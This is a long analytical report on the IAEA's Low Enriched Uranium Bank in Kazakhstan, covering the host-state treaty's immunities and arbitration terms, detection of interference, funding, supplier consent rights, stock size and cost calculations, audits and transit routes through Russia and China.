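The treaty also allows the IAEA to send safety and security review missions, in consultation with Kazakhstan. A team of three IAEA staff members and three outside experts came in early September 2025, according to Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025). Before the visit, Ulba assessed its own safety and security, and the two sides held five online meetings. The team then read the documents, walked through the site and discussed its findings with the plant. Heads of the Kazakh regulator and representatives of the National Guard also took part.

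The mission concluded that Ulba had taken all necessary measures, including physical security, to protect people and the environment. Its leader, L. Valivety, said the team was "pleased with the way the LEU Bank is functioning". The team also recommended improvements, but Ulba does not list them.

This is good evidence that the store is well run, but the account comes from the company under review, which had months of notice and an interest in a good result. Such a mission can find an outdated procedure or a poorly maintained door, but it is not designed to catch an operator that behaves well during the visit and badly afterwards.

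### What the IAEA would notice, and how soon

The table assumes that the IAEA uses all its rights to fit seals and monitoring equipment.

| Interference | What would reveal it | How soon | What IAEA staff could do on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone secretly removes a cylinder | A missing cylinder or an instrument record | At once with live monitoring; otherwise at the next check | Count and reseal the rest |
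| Someone takes or replaces uranium inside a cylinder | A broken seal, a change in weight or a sample that does not match | At the next check of that cylinder | Weigh and sample it |
| Ulba's staff enter for work outside their contract | A difference between the log and the instruments | When the IAEA compares them | Question Ulba |
| Ulba neglects the store or the cylinders | Overdue certificates or a review mission | After months or years | Ask for repairs |
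| The host seizes the store or shuts the IAEA out | A lost signal or staff turned away at the gate | At once, or on the next visit | Report to Vienna |

Secret theft is the least likely of these to succeed. A thief would need lifting equipment and a truck to move a full cylinder, and anyone who counted the cylinders would notice the gap. Even without live monitoring, the IAEA should discover the loss before long, because it has to reach a safeguards conclusion every year. A delay of some weeks would be tolerable, because the thief would still need an enrichment plant to make the uranium usable in a bomb.

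But the bank is also supposed to supply fuel, and detection helps much less with that. A power company with an empty reactor needs the cylinders, and proof that Kazakhstan has blocked them will not fuel the reactor. If Kazakh soldiers entered the store, the IAEA's instruments could alert it within minutes, and its staff could photograph the broken seals if the soldiers let them in. The Director General could ask for police, which would help against thieves or protesters, but the request would go to the government that had sent the soldiers.

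The host could also obstruct the bank without breaking a seal. Access is subject to safety and security rules, and Ulba needs a Kazakh licence. A regulator could cite a suspected fault and suspend the licence or stop cylinders from being moved. Sometimes that would be the right decision, and the IAEA would want a regulator willing to make it, but it might also be a pretext for delaying a delivery to a country that Kazakhstan or one of its neighbours did not want supplied.

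The two cases could look identical from inside the store. The IAEA's best protection is its own recent evidence. Valid cylinder certificates, instrument records and a favourable review would make an invented safety problem hard to defend. The agency would still have to argue its case with Kazakhstan, and if necessary before arbitrators, while the cylinders stayed where they were.

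## Protecting the fuel in law from the host

If Kazakhstan held up a delivery, the IAEA would have to rely on the host-state agreement. The agency's Board approved the text on 11 June 2015, eleven weeks before the two sides signed it. The Kazakh Senate approved it on 9 December 2016, according to TASS's *International Atomic Energy Agency selects Kazakhstan for storing uranium*. The ratification law, which Kazakhstan published with the agreement, is dated 22 December, and the agreement entered into force on 31 January 2017. The English, Russian and Kazakh texts are equally authentic, but the English text prevails if they differ. The IAEA also published a French translation, *Accord entre l’Agence internationale de l’énergie atomique et le gouvernement* (2017).

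The treaty makes most kinds of interference with the fuel unlawful. How much that would help a state awaiting delivery depends on the details of a few articles.

### Kazakh law inside the store

The bank is on Kazakh soil and mostly under Kazakh law. When Kazakhstan was still only a potential host, Vovchok, in a chapter of Yudin, discussed whether such a bank would be extraterritorial, meaning exempt from the law of the country around it. The treaty does not give the bank that status. Article IV gives the IAEA jurisdiction only over its representative office in Kazakhstan. Kazakh law still applies at that office, as it does at the bank, and Kazakh courts may hear cases, except where the treaty provides otherwise.

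The fuel's protection therefore comes from the exceptions:

- Immunity from the courts. No Kazakh court may hear a case against the IAEA or its property unless the agency has expressly waived its immunity in that case. Even then, the waiver does not allow the court to enforce a judgment against the property.
- Immunity from interference. Kazakhstan may not search, requisition, confiscate or expropriate IAEA property, whether by executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action.
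- Inviolability. No one may go to the fuel without the Director General's consent, apart from the permitted inspections, contract work and emergencies.

Because the treaty covers legislative action, it protects the fuel from parliament as well as from the police. Parliament could repeal a guarantee in an ordinary Kazakh statute. Under the treaty, a statute that took the fuel would breach Kazakhstan's international obligations, although Kazakh officials might still enforce it.

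The immunities apply wherever the property is and whoever holds it, so they cover the cylinders even though Ulba's staff look after them every day. If Ulba went bankrupt, its creditors could not treat the IAEA's uranium as one of Ulba's assets.

The building is less well protected than the uranium. The treaty defines the bank as the physical stock of uranium, and it makes the stock and the representative office inviolable. It defines the building separately, as a storage facility that Kazakhstan provides, and requires Kazakhstan to limit access to it but does not call it inviolable. The IAEA could argue that it holds the building under the agreement, so its immunity for property it holds applies. If a tribunal disagreed, a creditor of Ulba could get an order against the building or the lifting equipment. The uranium would still be immune, but it would be hard to move.

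The treaty also protects the people who would have to prove a breach. Kazakhstan may not arrest or detain IAEA officials or the outside experts on the agency's missions, and it may not take them to court over what they say, write or do in their official work. Kazakh citizens in these roles are also immune for their official acts, but they can be arrested. The IAEA would therefore be wise to send foreigners to inspect the store if it expected a confrontation.

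The agency's archives are inviolable too, and they include any video or computer data about the bank that the IAEA owns or holds. Kazakh investigators could not lawfully seize an IAEA recording of officials breaking in. Ulba's entry log is not part of the archives, because Ulba writes and keeps it. A copy held by the IAEA in Vienna would be, so the agency has good reason to ask for copies regularly, before any dispute arises.

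Kazakhstan remains bound by these rules even if it accuses an inspector of abusing them. It must first consult the IAEA and, if that fails, go to arbitration. If it wins, it may withdraw immunity only from the person concerned, and only if this does not hamper the agency's main work.

### Taxes and exports

Article VI exempts the IAEA and its property from taxes and frees the agency from registration fees and stamp duty on the bank's transactions. The agency pays value-added tax when it buys goods and services, but Kazakhstan must refund it at least once a year. The exemption does not cover charges for public services or taxes on the owner of a building that the IAEA uses.

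Kazakhstan could therefore put a new tax on Ulba. Much of the cost would fall on the Kazakh side, which pays to store the fuel, including heating, electricity and staff, except for one euro a year from the IAEA. The IAEA is more exposed when it ships fuel, because it pays for moving the cylinders around the site, sampling and analysing the uranium, and preparing the shipping documents. A tax on those services could make a delivery more expensive, but it would not give Kazakhstan a right to stop one.

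An export ban would do much more damage, since fuel that cannot leave Kazakhstan is no use to a foreign reactor. Article VI exempts the IAEA's property from customs duties and from all prohibitions and restrictions on imports and exports. Article II also bars Kazakhstan from obstructing the storage or movement of property that the bank needs for its work, and requires it to complete the necessary procedures as quickly as possible.

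The treaty gives Kazakhstan no say in who receives the fuel. States apply to the IAEA for uranium, although World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan signs IAEA 'fuel bank' agreement* stated that they would apply to Kazakhstan. Disliking a buyer would not give the Kazakh government a lawful reason to keep the cylinders in Oskemen.

Kazakhstan could still find lawful reasons to delay a shipment. The IAEA has to announce shipments in advance, and Article II makes the freedom of movement subject to the treaty's safety and security rules. The duty to complete procedures as quickly as possible has no fixed deadline. An official who wanted to hold up a shipment could ask for another document or check, and the IAEA would have trouble showing when an ordinary delay had become unlawful.

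The IAEA can also avoid two legal problems by keeping ownership of the fuel until it has left Kazakhstan. First, the export exemption covers the agency's property, so if a buyer took ownership in Oskemen, Kazakhstan could argue that the cylinders had lost the exemption before they reached the border. Second, the treaty requires the agency to get the government's agreement before selling or transferring, inside Kazakhstan, any property it imported or acquired under the tax and customs exemptions.

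### How long arbitration could take

Under Article XVIII, the two sides first try to settle disputes by negotiation or in some other way they both accept. If they fail, the dispute goes to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. The Director General names one, Kazakhstan names another, and those two choose the third, who presides.

If Kazakhstan expected to lose, it could delay the formation of a tribunal by refusing to name an arbitrator, but it could not prevent it. Under the treaty, if one side has not named an arbitrator within six months, the other may ask the President of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, to name one. Either side may also ask the President to name the third arbitrator if the first two cannot agree on one within six months of their own appointment.

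Kazakhstan could slow arbitration a good deal. If the IAEA named its arbitrator on the day the talks failed and Kazakhstan named nobody, the President could appoint the second arbitrator six months later. The two arbitrators would then have another six months to agree on a third before either side could ask the President to choose. A year could pass before the tribunal existed, and the treaty sets no deadline for its decision.

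One refuelling lasts a large reactor roughly a year. If a power company asked for help when its reactor was already running low, the reactor could be idle before the arbitrators met. The treaty does not mention interim orders, which would let the tribunal require Kazakhstan to release a shipment while the case continued. The arbitrators might decide that they had that power anyway, but they could use it only after they had been appointed.

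Arbitration is better suited to disputes about money or what a clause means. A tribunal could decide who pays for removing the bank, or whether Kazakhstan had a good reason to enter the store. It could also find that Kazakhstan had broken the treaty, and other governments would find it hard to dismiss that as the IAEA's opinion.

### Eight moves a host could make

The table lists eight ways Kazakhstan, or someone using its courts, could take, tax or delay the fuel, and shows whether and how the treaty protects against each.

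| Move | Main protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament expropriates the fuel | Article IV bars expropriation, including by legislation | Officials may obey the Kazakh statute anyway |
| A creditor seeks a court order to attach the fuel | Article IV bars court action and enforcement against IAEA property | The building and Ulba's equipment; the fuel itself if a foreign court does not recognise the immunity |
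| The government introduces a new tax | Article VI exempts the IAEA and its property | Taxes on Ulba, which may raise handling prices |
| The government bans exports | Articles II and VI protect movement and exempt the fuel from bans | Delay over safety checks and documents |
| The regulator withdraws Ulba's licence | Articles II and XVII require Kazakhstan to provide a licensed operator and see that Ulba's work continues | The time without an operator |
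| Officials invent an emergency | Article IV allows entry only for urgent action and still bars confiscation | Officials decide what counts as an emergency and how long it lasts |
| Kazakhstan declines to renew the treaty | Article XIX requires at least a year's notice | The IAEA must find another home for the fuel and pay for the move |
| Soldiers seize the store | Article IV bars seizure; Articles XVIII and XIX offer arbitration and termination | The fuel is in the soldiers' hands |

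The treaty is strongest when an ordinary judge or official has to apply it. If a creditor asked a court in Oskemen for the cylinders, the judge would have a clear rule against the claim and probably no political reason to ignore it. A tax inspector would be in the same position.

Kazakhstan's control over the operator's licence is harder to guard against. Article XVII prevents Kazakhstan from using its regulator's decision as an excuse for a stoppage, but a replacement for Ulba would need experience with full cylinders of UF6 and a licence from the same regulator. The IAEA could reject an unsuitable company, but the store would then be without an operator for longer, and the treaty sets no deadline for replacing one.

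In an emergency, Kazakh officials may enter without the Director General's consent, but the ban on confiscation still applies. If a cylinder leaked, officials could enter to stop the leak, but they would break the treaty if they then kept the other 59 cylinders from leaving because of a quarrel with the buyer. Kazakhstan must also report emergencies to the IAEA immediately, which would help expose a false alarm. It would have to either describe a danger that the IAEA's instruments could check or explain why it had sent people into the store without reporting one.

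A government that wanted to stop one delivery would probably prefer a regulatory pretext to more dramatic moves. It could suspend Ulba's licence over a suspected valve fault and promise a new operator soon, then ask for further checks once that operator was in place. By the time the IAEA had shown that these were pretexts, the buyer might have found fuel elsewhere or shut its reactor. The treaty makes this conduct unlawful if Kazakhstan acts in bad faith, but the IAEA would have to prove bad faith.

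The treaty clearly protects the fuel from seizure, but none of the IAEA's remedies would give it physical control of a cylinder that Kazakh soldiers refused to release. The agency could go to arbitration and claim its costs, since Article XVI makes Kazakhstan responsible for breaches by its officials and for the resulting expense. It could also end the treaty, but that would take a year and would not bring back the fuel. Safeguards would continue to apply, so the agency could report any diversion to the Security Council.

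### Who pays when the bank leaves

The treaty limits when Kazakhstan can end it. It runs for ten years and renews automatically for another ten unless one side gives written notice at least a year before the term ends. Between renewal dates, it can end only if both sides agree or if one side gives a year's notice because the other has seriously broken it.

The bill for moving the bank depends on how the treaty ends:

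| Reason for the move | Who pays |
|---|---|
| The term runs out, whichever side declined to renew | IAEA |
| Both sides agree to end the treaty | IAEA |
| Kazakhstan ends it because the IAEA broke it | IAEA |
| The IAEA ends it because Kazakhstan broke it | Kazakhstan |
| Both sides agree to use another site in Kazakhstan | Whichever side asked for the change |

A Kazakh government that no longer wanted the bank would therefore save money by letting the treaty expire. If it broke the treaty and the IAEA responded by ending it, Kazakhstan would have to pay to send 60 cylinders abroad, whereas it would pay nothing for their removal at the end of the term. This is a useful incentive to wait, but it leaves the IAEA to pay for the removal if Kazakhstan decides not to continue, which it is free to do every ten years. The donors' contributions may not cover that cost, because the IAEA expected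 them to fund only the first ten years of operation, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank*.

A year is also very little time to move the uranium. The IAEA took more than six years to get from its first call for a host to a finished store. After a notice of non-renewal, the agency would almost certainly reach the end of the term with its uranium still in Oskemen. Article XIX keeps the arbitration and liability clauses in force for some time after the treaty ends, along with the provisions needed to close the bank. It also requires the two sides to cooperate so that the bank closes quickly.

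The host-state agreement does not list the immunities among the provisions that survive its end. The IAEA could argue strongly that it could not close the bank in an orderly way if Kazakhstan were free to confiscate the fuel in the meantime. Kazakhstan is also a party to the general agreement on the IAEA's privileges and immunities, which does not expire with the host-state agreement. The transit agreement with Russia is also open-ended, although the IAEA must tell Russia immediately if the host-state agreement ends or is suspended. The agency would keep some legal protection and a possible route for removing the fuel, but a sentence extending the immunities until the last cylinder had left would have been safer.

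The clause on serious breaches has another weakness. Kazakhstan could accuse the IAEA of a serious breach and give a year's notice in the middle of a term. The IAEA could go to arbitration, but the treaty does not say that this pauses the notice period. The tribunal might take a year to form, so the notice could expire before it ruled. The agency might then have to start moving the fuel, even if the arbitrators later found no breach. This would be risky for Kazakhstan, because a false accusation could itself count as a breach and leave it to pay for removing the fuel.

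The first term ends on 31 January 2027, so either side had until 31 January 2026 to give notice. If neither did, the treaty continues until 31 January 2037. Notice goes through diplomatic channels and the treaty does not require anyone to publish it, so a state relying on the bank should ask the IAEA whether either side gave notice. Kazakhstan's willingness in May 2026 to take in Iran's enriched uranium suggests that it still wanted a role in storing other countries' nuclear material, but that is weak evidence that it let this treaty continue.

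A similar agreement could improve on these terms without adding much to the host's burden. The notice period should be as long as the owner would realistically need to find another host and prepare a store. A host that declines to renew could pay part of the removal costs. A notice that alleges a breach should have no effect until the arbitrators have ruled on the allegation.

### Why Kazakhstan may keep its promise

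The IAEA has no means of enforcing the treaty, but the treaty could still hold because Kazakhstan would probably lose more than it gained by breaking it. This is an inference from the country's interests, since its conduct offers little evidence. No request for fuel had tested Kazakhstan's compliance when The Astana Times published the operator's account.

Kazakhstan would have little use for the fuel. When it signed the treaty with the IAEA in 2015, it had no enrichment plant or nuclear power plants, and it held more than 15% of the world's uranium reserves.

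Kazakhstan could try to sell the uranium, which Ulba has the equipment to turn into fuel pellets. But the IAEA has the identification number of every cylinder and would still claim the contents, and few power companies would want fuel from a seller who did not own it. The position would be especially awkward for Kazatomprom, which sold the agency almost half of the stock, because its own government would be taking back goods a customer had paid for.

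Seizing the bank's uranium could hurt Kazakhstan's much larger trade in uranium. Power companies pay for a reliable supply, and a government that seized one customer's uranium at its state company's plant would give every other customer a reason to buy elsewhere. It would also offend the bank's donors, including the United States, the European Union, Kuwait, Norway and the United Arab Emirates.

Kazakhstan has also gained prestige from hosting. The White House said in 2015 that volunteering for the role had "further cemented its reputation" as a leader in non-proliferation, according to Kazinform's *White House welcomes agreement to establish IAEA LEU Bank in Kazakhstan*. TASS reported in 2016 that this standing was the main reason the IAEA had chosen the country. Such compliments are routine, but the government evidently valued them, since it sought the role and asked for almost no rent.

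Kazakhstan would also risk losing other help from the IAEA if it took the agency's uranium. In April 2023 the two sides signed a five-year plan to cooperate on nuclear power infrastructure, radiation safety, food security and nuclear medicine, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan and IAEA agreement to strengthen nuclear cooperation* (2023).

The plan also points to a way these interests could change. If Kazakhstan builds nuclear power plants, reactor fuel on its own territory will become more useful to it. It would want that fuel most in a crisis that cut off foreign enrichment, when other states might also be asking for the same 90 tonnes. As an IAEA member, Kazakhstan could apply to buy from the bank, which gives it a lawful alternative to seizure. It would have a motive to block exports only if another state were ahead of it or the stock were too small for both.

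Kazakhstan's concern for its reputation also protects the fuel better against seizure than against delay. Soldiers in the store would be international news, but perhaps only the buyer and a few diplomats would notice a slow licensing decision about a valve. The buyer might also have powerful enemies. If Russia or China, the two transit states, quietly asked for a delay, Kazakhstan might decide that refusing would do it more harm than annoying the IAEA. In that situation, a fixed deadline for releasing a shipment would help the agency more than a stronger ban on seizure, because everyone could see when Kazakhstan had missed it.

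## Paying for the fuel, buying it without conditions and moving it

Governments other than Kazakhstan's could also keep the fuel from a buyer. Countries that mined or enriched the uranium might claim a say in who receives it, and the cylinders must cross at least one other country to reach the open sea. The IAEA had to deal with both problems before it could stock the bank. It had the money long before then, and the delay saved it a lot of money.

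### What the donors gave and how long it will last

The United States gave almost half of the $100 million that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) required from others, and four other donors had promised the rest by March 2009. The dates below come from NTI's fact sheet *IAEA LEU Bank*, and the sums come from NTI's *IAEA LEU Bank Donors*.

| Donor | Date of commitment | Pledged | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
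| Nuclear Threat Initiative | September 2006 | $50 million | $50 million |
| United States | 28 December 2007 | $49.54 million | $49.54 million |
| Norway | 27 February 2008 | $5 million | $5 million |
| United Arab Emirates | 7 August 2008 | $10 million | $10 million |
| European Union | 8 December 2008 | Up to €24.4 million | €22.8 million |
| Kuwait | 5 March 2009 | $10 million | $10 million |
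| Kazakhstan | – | $400,000 | $400,000 |

The World Nuclear Transport Institute, an industry association, added €10,000. The European Union set aside €20 million of its pledge for buying uranium and €4.4 million for safety and security. It intended the €4.4 million to protect the fuel in transit as well as in storage, according to the European External Action Service's *The EU co-funded Low Enriched Uranium Bank becomes operational* (2019).

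Estimates of how long the money would last have increased. In August 2015 Yukiya Amano, then Director General, said it would cover the first ten years of operation, World Nuclear News reported. By the first delivery in October 2019 the agency expected it to cover 20 years, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*. The IAEA's page on the bank's funding gives "at least 20 years", and Jawerth puts the end date at 2036, which is the best current figure.

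The bank's finances suggest that the money could last even longer. *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (IAEA, 2025) show that the fund held €15.8 million in cash and investments at the end of 2024. It spent €0.67 million that year, nearly half of it on salaries, and earned almost as much in interest. In 2022 it spent about €0.6 million, according to *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2022* (IAEA, 2023). At the 2024 rate of spending, the money would last more than 20 years even if it earned no interest.

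But the fund's cash and investments also fell by €7.7 million during 2024. Interest nearly covered the running costs, so they cannot explain the drop. The money must have gone elsewhere, perhaps back to a donor or to another IAEA programme. Two more drops of that size would almost empty the fund. The IAEA may also need this money to move the uranium if the host-state agreement expires.

Besides the $400,000 in the table, Kazakhstan pays the storage costs and receives one euro a year in return. While the host-state agreement was still a draft, a Kazakh envoy estimated maintenance and storage at $10,000 to $15,000 a year, according to Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan to spend $10-15 thousand a year on nuclear fuel bank*. That seems very low for heating, electricity, offices and staff. The estimate may cover only what the bank adds to Ulba's existing costs. Rauf notes that Kazakhstan also pays to apply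 safeguards to the store.

### How a supplier could block a release

A country that exports nuclear material often keeps consent rights over it, so the buyer may need that country's permission to pass the material to anyone else, enrich it further or reprocess it after use. People in the trade call these rights flags because they can follow the material through later sales. One batch may carry more than one flag if one country mined the uranium and another enriched it.

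If a supplier's government kept such a right over the bank's uranium, the IAEA would need that government's permission to hand over the cylinders. It would need this even after a state had lost its fuel supply and met all the Board's conditions, and the Director General had approved its request. The government might be the one that cut off the state's fuel, and if it refused, the state would be no better off than if the bank did not exist.

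In 2009 ElBaradei said that the IAEA would buy by open tender, and only from sellers who attached no conditions that conflicted with the bank's purpose. Some supplier states later insisted that the agency would have to respect their flags and get their consent before each transfer. The Secretariat, the agency's staff under the Director General, refused. According to Rauf, it argued that only the IAEA's statute and the Board's decisions should govern a release. Russia had already set a precedent by authorising the agency in advance to pass on fuel from Angarsk.

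The supplier states had some reason to worry. An exporter doesn't want its uranium to end up in another country's weapons programme, and its own law may require it to keep control of the material. But Rauf considers the bank's terms stricter than any national export controls and stricter than the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries. The buyer must use the fuel at the power plant that lost its supply, and needs the IAEA's consent to enrich or re-export it. A national veto would add little protection against weapons use and would mainly allow a supplier state to refuse for political reasons.

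The model supply agreement does not fully rule out such a veto. One clause subjects the fuel to whatever conditions the IAEA needs to meet its obligations to the states where the uranium originated or was processed. The effect of this clause depends on what the IAEA promised those states when it bought the uranium. A promise of peaceful use would add no new restriction, because the buyer has to promise that anyway, but if the IAEA gave one of the states a say over transfers, that state would have a veto.

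### What the 2018 tender settled

The IAEA chose two suppliers, Kazatomprom and the French company Orano Cycle. The United Nations Global Marketplace's award notice, *Supply of Low Enriched Uranium (LEU) for the IAEA LEU Bank* (2018), is dated 16 November 2018. The IAEA called the purchase its largest since 1957. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA buys uranium for LEU Bank*, the agency does not publish contract prices and took extra measures to protect information about this purchase.

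No published account appears to explain how the contracts dealt with consent rights. The agency probably got the terms it wanted, since it had said for years that it would not buy on any others. But that is an inference, and a state that plans to rely on the bank should ask for firmer evidence.

A company cannot waive its government's rights, so the IAEA would have needed assurances from France and Kazakhstan as well as from the two sellers. Other governments might also have claims, including Russia, which enriched the uranium that Kazatomprom sold. France no longer mines uranium, so Orano's must have been mined in other countries, some of which may attach conditions to their exports.

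Rauf had recommended buying directly from governments, partly for this reason. He thought that buying from enrichment companies, power companies or traders could also bring debts, liability and corruption, and he wanted the uranium to be free of old commercial disputes. The agency instead bought from two companies, although both are mostly owned by their governments. Rauf also suggested gifts of uranium to the bank, including some from Iran, which had just agreed to get rid of most of its LEU under its 2015 deal with six world powers.

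Before paying for the goods, anyone setting up a similar reserve should get written consent from every government with a claim on them. For an AI reserve, these would include governments that control the export of chips. The consent should cover all future transfers that meet the reserve's rules, as Russia's does at Angarsk. The owner should then publish the consent so that buyers can check it before they need the reserve.

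### How much uranium the bank holds

The IAEA's accounts list the bank's stock as 90,183 kilograms, counting only the uranium. UF6 is about two-thirds uranium by weight, so the stock weighs roughly 133 tonnes as UF6. It is held in 60 cylinders, each containing about 1.5 tonnes of uranium in 2.2 tonnes of UF6. The IAEA's page on the bank describes the stock as 90 tonnes of UF6, but that figure is therefore the weight of the uranium alone.

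The stock also contains two grades of fuel, with about 63 tonnes at 4.95% U-235 and 27 tonnes at 1.6%. If Ulba's 60 cylinders are equally full, 42 hold the 4.95% fuel and 18 hold the 1.6% fuel.

Rauf's sketch of the stock had included a third grade, enriched to 3.2%. A buyer can do without it because a suitably equipped plant can make it by mixing the other two in roughly equal parts. Blending the whole stock would give 90 tonnes at about 3.9%. But a power company that needed fuel close to 5% could use only the 63 tonnes of the richer grade. That would be enough for about two refuellings of a large reactor, rather than the usual estimate of three.

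### What the fuel cost in 2018 and would cost now

The price of LEU depends largely on the amount of natural uranium that goes into the enrichment plant and the amount of work needed to enrich it, which the industry measures in separative work units (SWU). Both amounts depend on the share of U-235 in the product (*p*), in natural uranium (*f*, 0.711%) and in the waste (*t*). A plant that leaves less U-235 in the waste needs less natural uranium but more enrichment work. This example uses an assumed *t* of 0.25%.

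For each kilogram of product:

- Natural uranium: F = (p − t) / (f − t)
- Waste: W = F − 1
- Enrichment work: S = V(p) + W × V(t) − F × V(f)

The function V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x) / x) assigns a value to uranium at enrichment level x, written as a fraction rather than a percentage.

Each kilogram of uranium enriched to 4.95% requires (4.95 − 0.25) / (0.711 − 0.25), or 10.2 kilograms, of natural uranium and leaves 9.2 kilograms of waste. The enrichment work is 2.66 + 9.20 × 5.96 − 10.20 × 4.87, or 7.8 SWU. The weaker grade needs only 2.9 kilograms of natural uranium and 1.2 SWU per kilogram.

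The table gives totals for the bank's actual stock and for 90 tonnes entirely at 4.95%. The euro figures use the cost and market price per kilogram in the IAEA's accounts. The agency keeps its contracts secret, but the accounts show roughly what it paid.

| | Actual stock | 90 tonnes at 4.95% |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 723 tonnes | 918 tonnes |
| Enrichment work | 527,000 SWU | 704,000 SWU |
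| Cost at the prices the IAEA paid under its 2018 contracts | €55 million | €70 million |
| Market value at the end of 2024 | €299 million | €386 million |
| Natural uranium and enrichment at 2025–26 prices | $268 million | $347 million |

The last row combines the most recent prices for the two main inputs, uranium and enrichment. Uranium oxide cost $86.36 a pound at the end of July 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Uranium prices steady as EIA releases annual market report* (2026). That is about $225 per kilogram of uranium in the oxide. Enrichment cost an average of $200 per SWU at the end of December 2025, according to Urenco, a European enrichment company. The row leaves out conversion to UF6 and delivery, so a real purchase would cost more.

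The price of the richer grade rose more than fivefold, from €782 a kilogram under the 2018 contracts to €4,284 at the end of 2024. The IAEA still values the stock at €55 million, because its accounting rules use the original cost when the market price is higher.

In 2015 Rauf expected the uranium, cylinders and transport packaging to cost at least $130 million. The uranium and cylinders ended up costing roughly half that. Years of delay in negotiations luckily meant that the IAEA bought when uranium was cheap. The same purchase at the end of 2024 would have cost about twice as much as all the donors had given.

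A planner with a fixed budget cannot count on prices falling. If prices had risen, the IAEA would have had to buy a smaller stock or ask the donors for more money. Donors could avoid this risk by promising a quantity instead of a sum, or by giving the goods themselves, as NTI's original offer allowed.

The buyer must pay the full cost of replacing the fuel it takes, so rising prices do not reduce the stock after a sale. But they do make the fuel harder to afford, because a state that had just lost its supplier would have to pay several times what the IAEA paid.

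### Who checked the spending

The agency's external auditor warned in 2011 that buying the uranium carried high risks. The Board had already told the Director General to prepare a detailed financial and administrative plan, and said it would give direction on the project's governance. By October 2015, Rauf wrote, the Secretariat had apparently given the Board neither a detailed plan nor details of how it would buy the fuel. When asked, it cited the confidentiality of its procurement policy.

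Rauf called the Secretariat, the Board and the donor states all "delinquent" and thought the donors should have insisted on seeing the plans. In his view, a 2013 review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, had largely missed the issue. He wanted fuller disclosure and suggested that donors might call for an audit by independent technical and management experts. Rauf knew the project well as its former coordinator, but he was also judging his successors.

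Some checks have taken place since then. The external auditor approved the IAEA's accounts for 2022 and 2024 without reservations. India's Comptroller and Auditor General has audited the 2025 accounts, according to the European External Action Service's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026). At least one donor also demanded a report on its money. According to its 2022 accounts, the IAEA recorded €20 million for the bank as income only in 2021, when the donor accepted the final report. The accounts do not name the donor, but the sum matches what the European Union set aside for uranium.

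These audits can show that the IAEA's figures are reliable, but not whether the agency ran the project well or spent more than it had to, which is what Rauf wanted to know. No independent review of the kind he proposed appears to have been published.

Even at the dollar's weakest exchange rate since 2006, the donors' contributions were worth about €100 million. The uranium, the cylinders and the fund's remaining money came to about €71 million at the end of 2024, so roughly €30 million or more had gone on other things. Much of it may have paid for necessary work, such as years of staff time, technical missions and legal advice. A review of the whole project could show how much each part cost, which would help anyone budgeting for another reserve.

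### Getting the fuel in and out

The IAEA arranged its route through Russia before it signed the host-state agreement. The Board approved the Russian transit agreement and the text of the host-state agreement together, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements*. The IAEA and Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, signed the transit agreement on 18 June 2015. Rosatom must make sure the IAEA's uranium crosses Russia safely, securely and on time. According to Rauf, Russia may not interfere with, restrict or tax the cargo. A transit agreement with China followed in 2017.

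These agreements gave the IAEA the right to send the fuel, but it still needed companies to carry it. In September 2018 it signed a contract with Tenex, a Rosatom subsidiary, covering the transport of fuel and equipment in both directions (World Nuclear News, *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*). Tenex handles all the logistics inside Russia (NS Energy), and KTZ Express handles them in Kazakhstan (Nuclear Engineering International, 2019). Jawerth also mentions a separate contract with a Chinese carrier.

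Orano's cylinders took more than four weeks to reach Oskemen in 2019. Marta Ferrari, who ran the project for the IAEA at the time, said the journey gave the agency confidence that it could use the same route to supply a country that asked for fuel. But this was a planned delivery in peacetime, with every permit arranged in advance, so a state with an idle reactor might wait longer.

After Kazatomprom's cylinders arrived by train from Russia, Rafael Grossi, the new Director General, thanked both Russia and China for their help, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium*. But all the fuel in the bank came from or through Russia. The IAEA has the right to use the Chinese route, which Rauf expected to end at the port of Shanghai, but neither of its two deliveries used it.

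### When the buyer should take ownership

The IAEA did not want to be liable for an accident while the uranium was in transit. Rauf explains that suppliers therefore had to keep ownership until their cylinders reached Ulba, and that a buyer would have to take ownership there before its cylinders left. Power companies often buy fuel on similar terms, with the seller responsible for it until it reaches their site.

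This works well for deliveries to the bank, but if a buyer took ownership of outgoing fuel in Oskemen, the fuel might lose its exemption from Kazakh export bans. It might also lose its protection in Russia, because Rauf describes the transit agreement as covering uranium that the IAEA owns. The buyer would then bear the risk of an accident with less legal protection against government interference.

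The IAEA could instead keep ownership of the fuel through Kazakhstan and Russia until it reaches the port of St Petersburg, where fuel from Angarsk is handed over. The buyer could still agree to insure the shipment and pay for any accident from the moment the cylinders leave the store, though this might not free the agency from all liability.

### The Russian route since 2022

The bank has not received or sent any fuel since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so the route is untested in wartime. The invasion did not by itself cancel the open-ended transit agreement. The practical difficulties are probably greater than the legal ones. A buyer would need a shipping company willing to call at St Petersburg, an insurer willing to cover the cargo and a commercial bank willing to process the payment to Tenex. Western sanctions and the withdrawal of large shipping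 lines from Russia have made all three harder to find.

Sanctions may also limit where the fuel can go. A US law enacted in May 2024 bans imports of uranium enriched in Russia and allows waivers only until the start of 2028. This could prevent an American fabricator from accepting Kazatomprom's 28 cylinders, almost half of the stock. The buyer would then have to ask for Orano's cylinders or find a fabricator in another country.

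The political risk is harder to reduce. Russia is one of the few countries that sell enrichment commercially, so a state might well turn to the bank because Russia had cut it off. That state would then need Russia to let the replacement fuel through. The IAEA could point to Russia's promise not to interfere, but it would have no more power to enforce that promise than it has in Kazakhstan.

China is the obvious alternative, but it also sells enrichment services and might have its own reasons to delay a shipment. Kazatomprom already sends some natural uranium to Western customers across the Caspian Sea and through Azerbaijan and Georgia. That route avoids Russia and China, but the IAEA would need transit agreements with two more governments and carriers licensed to move enriched UF6.

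The IAEA could test its alternatives cheaply by sending a few empty cylinders from Oskemen to Shanghai. It would learn which permits, carriers and insurers were missing while no reactor was waiting for fuel. Empty cylinders would not face all the checks that full ones do, but the agency would at least have used the route once.

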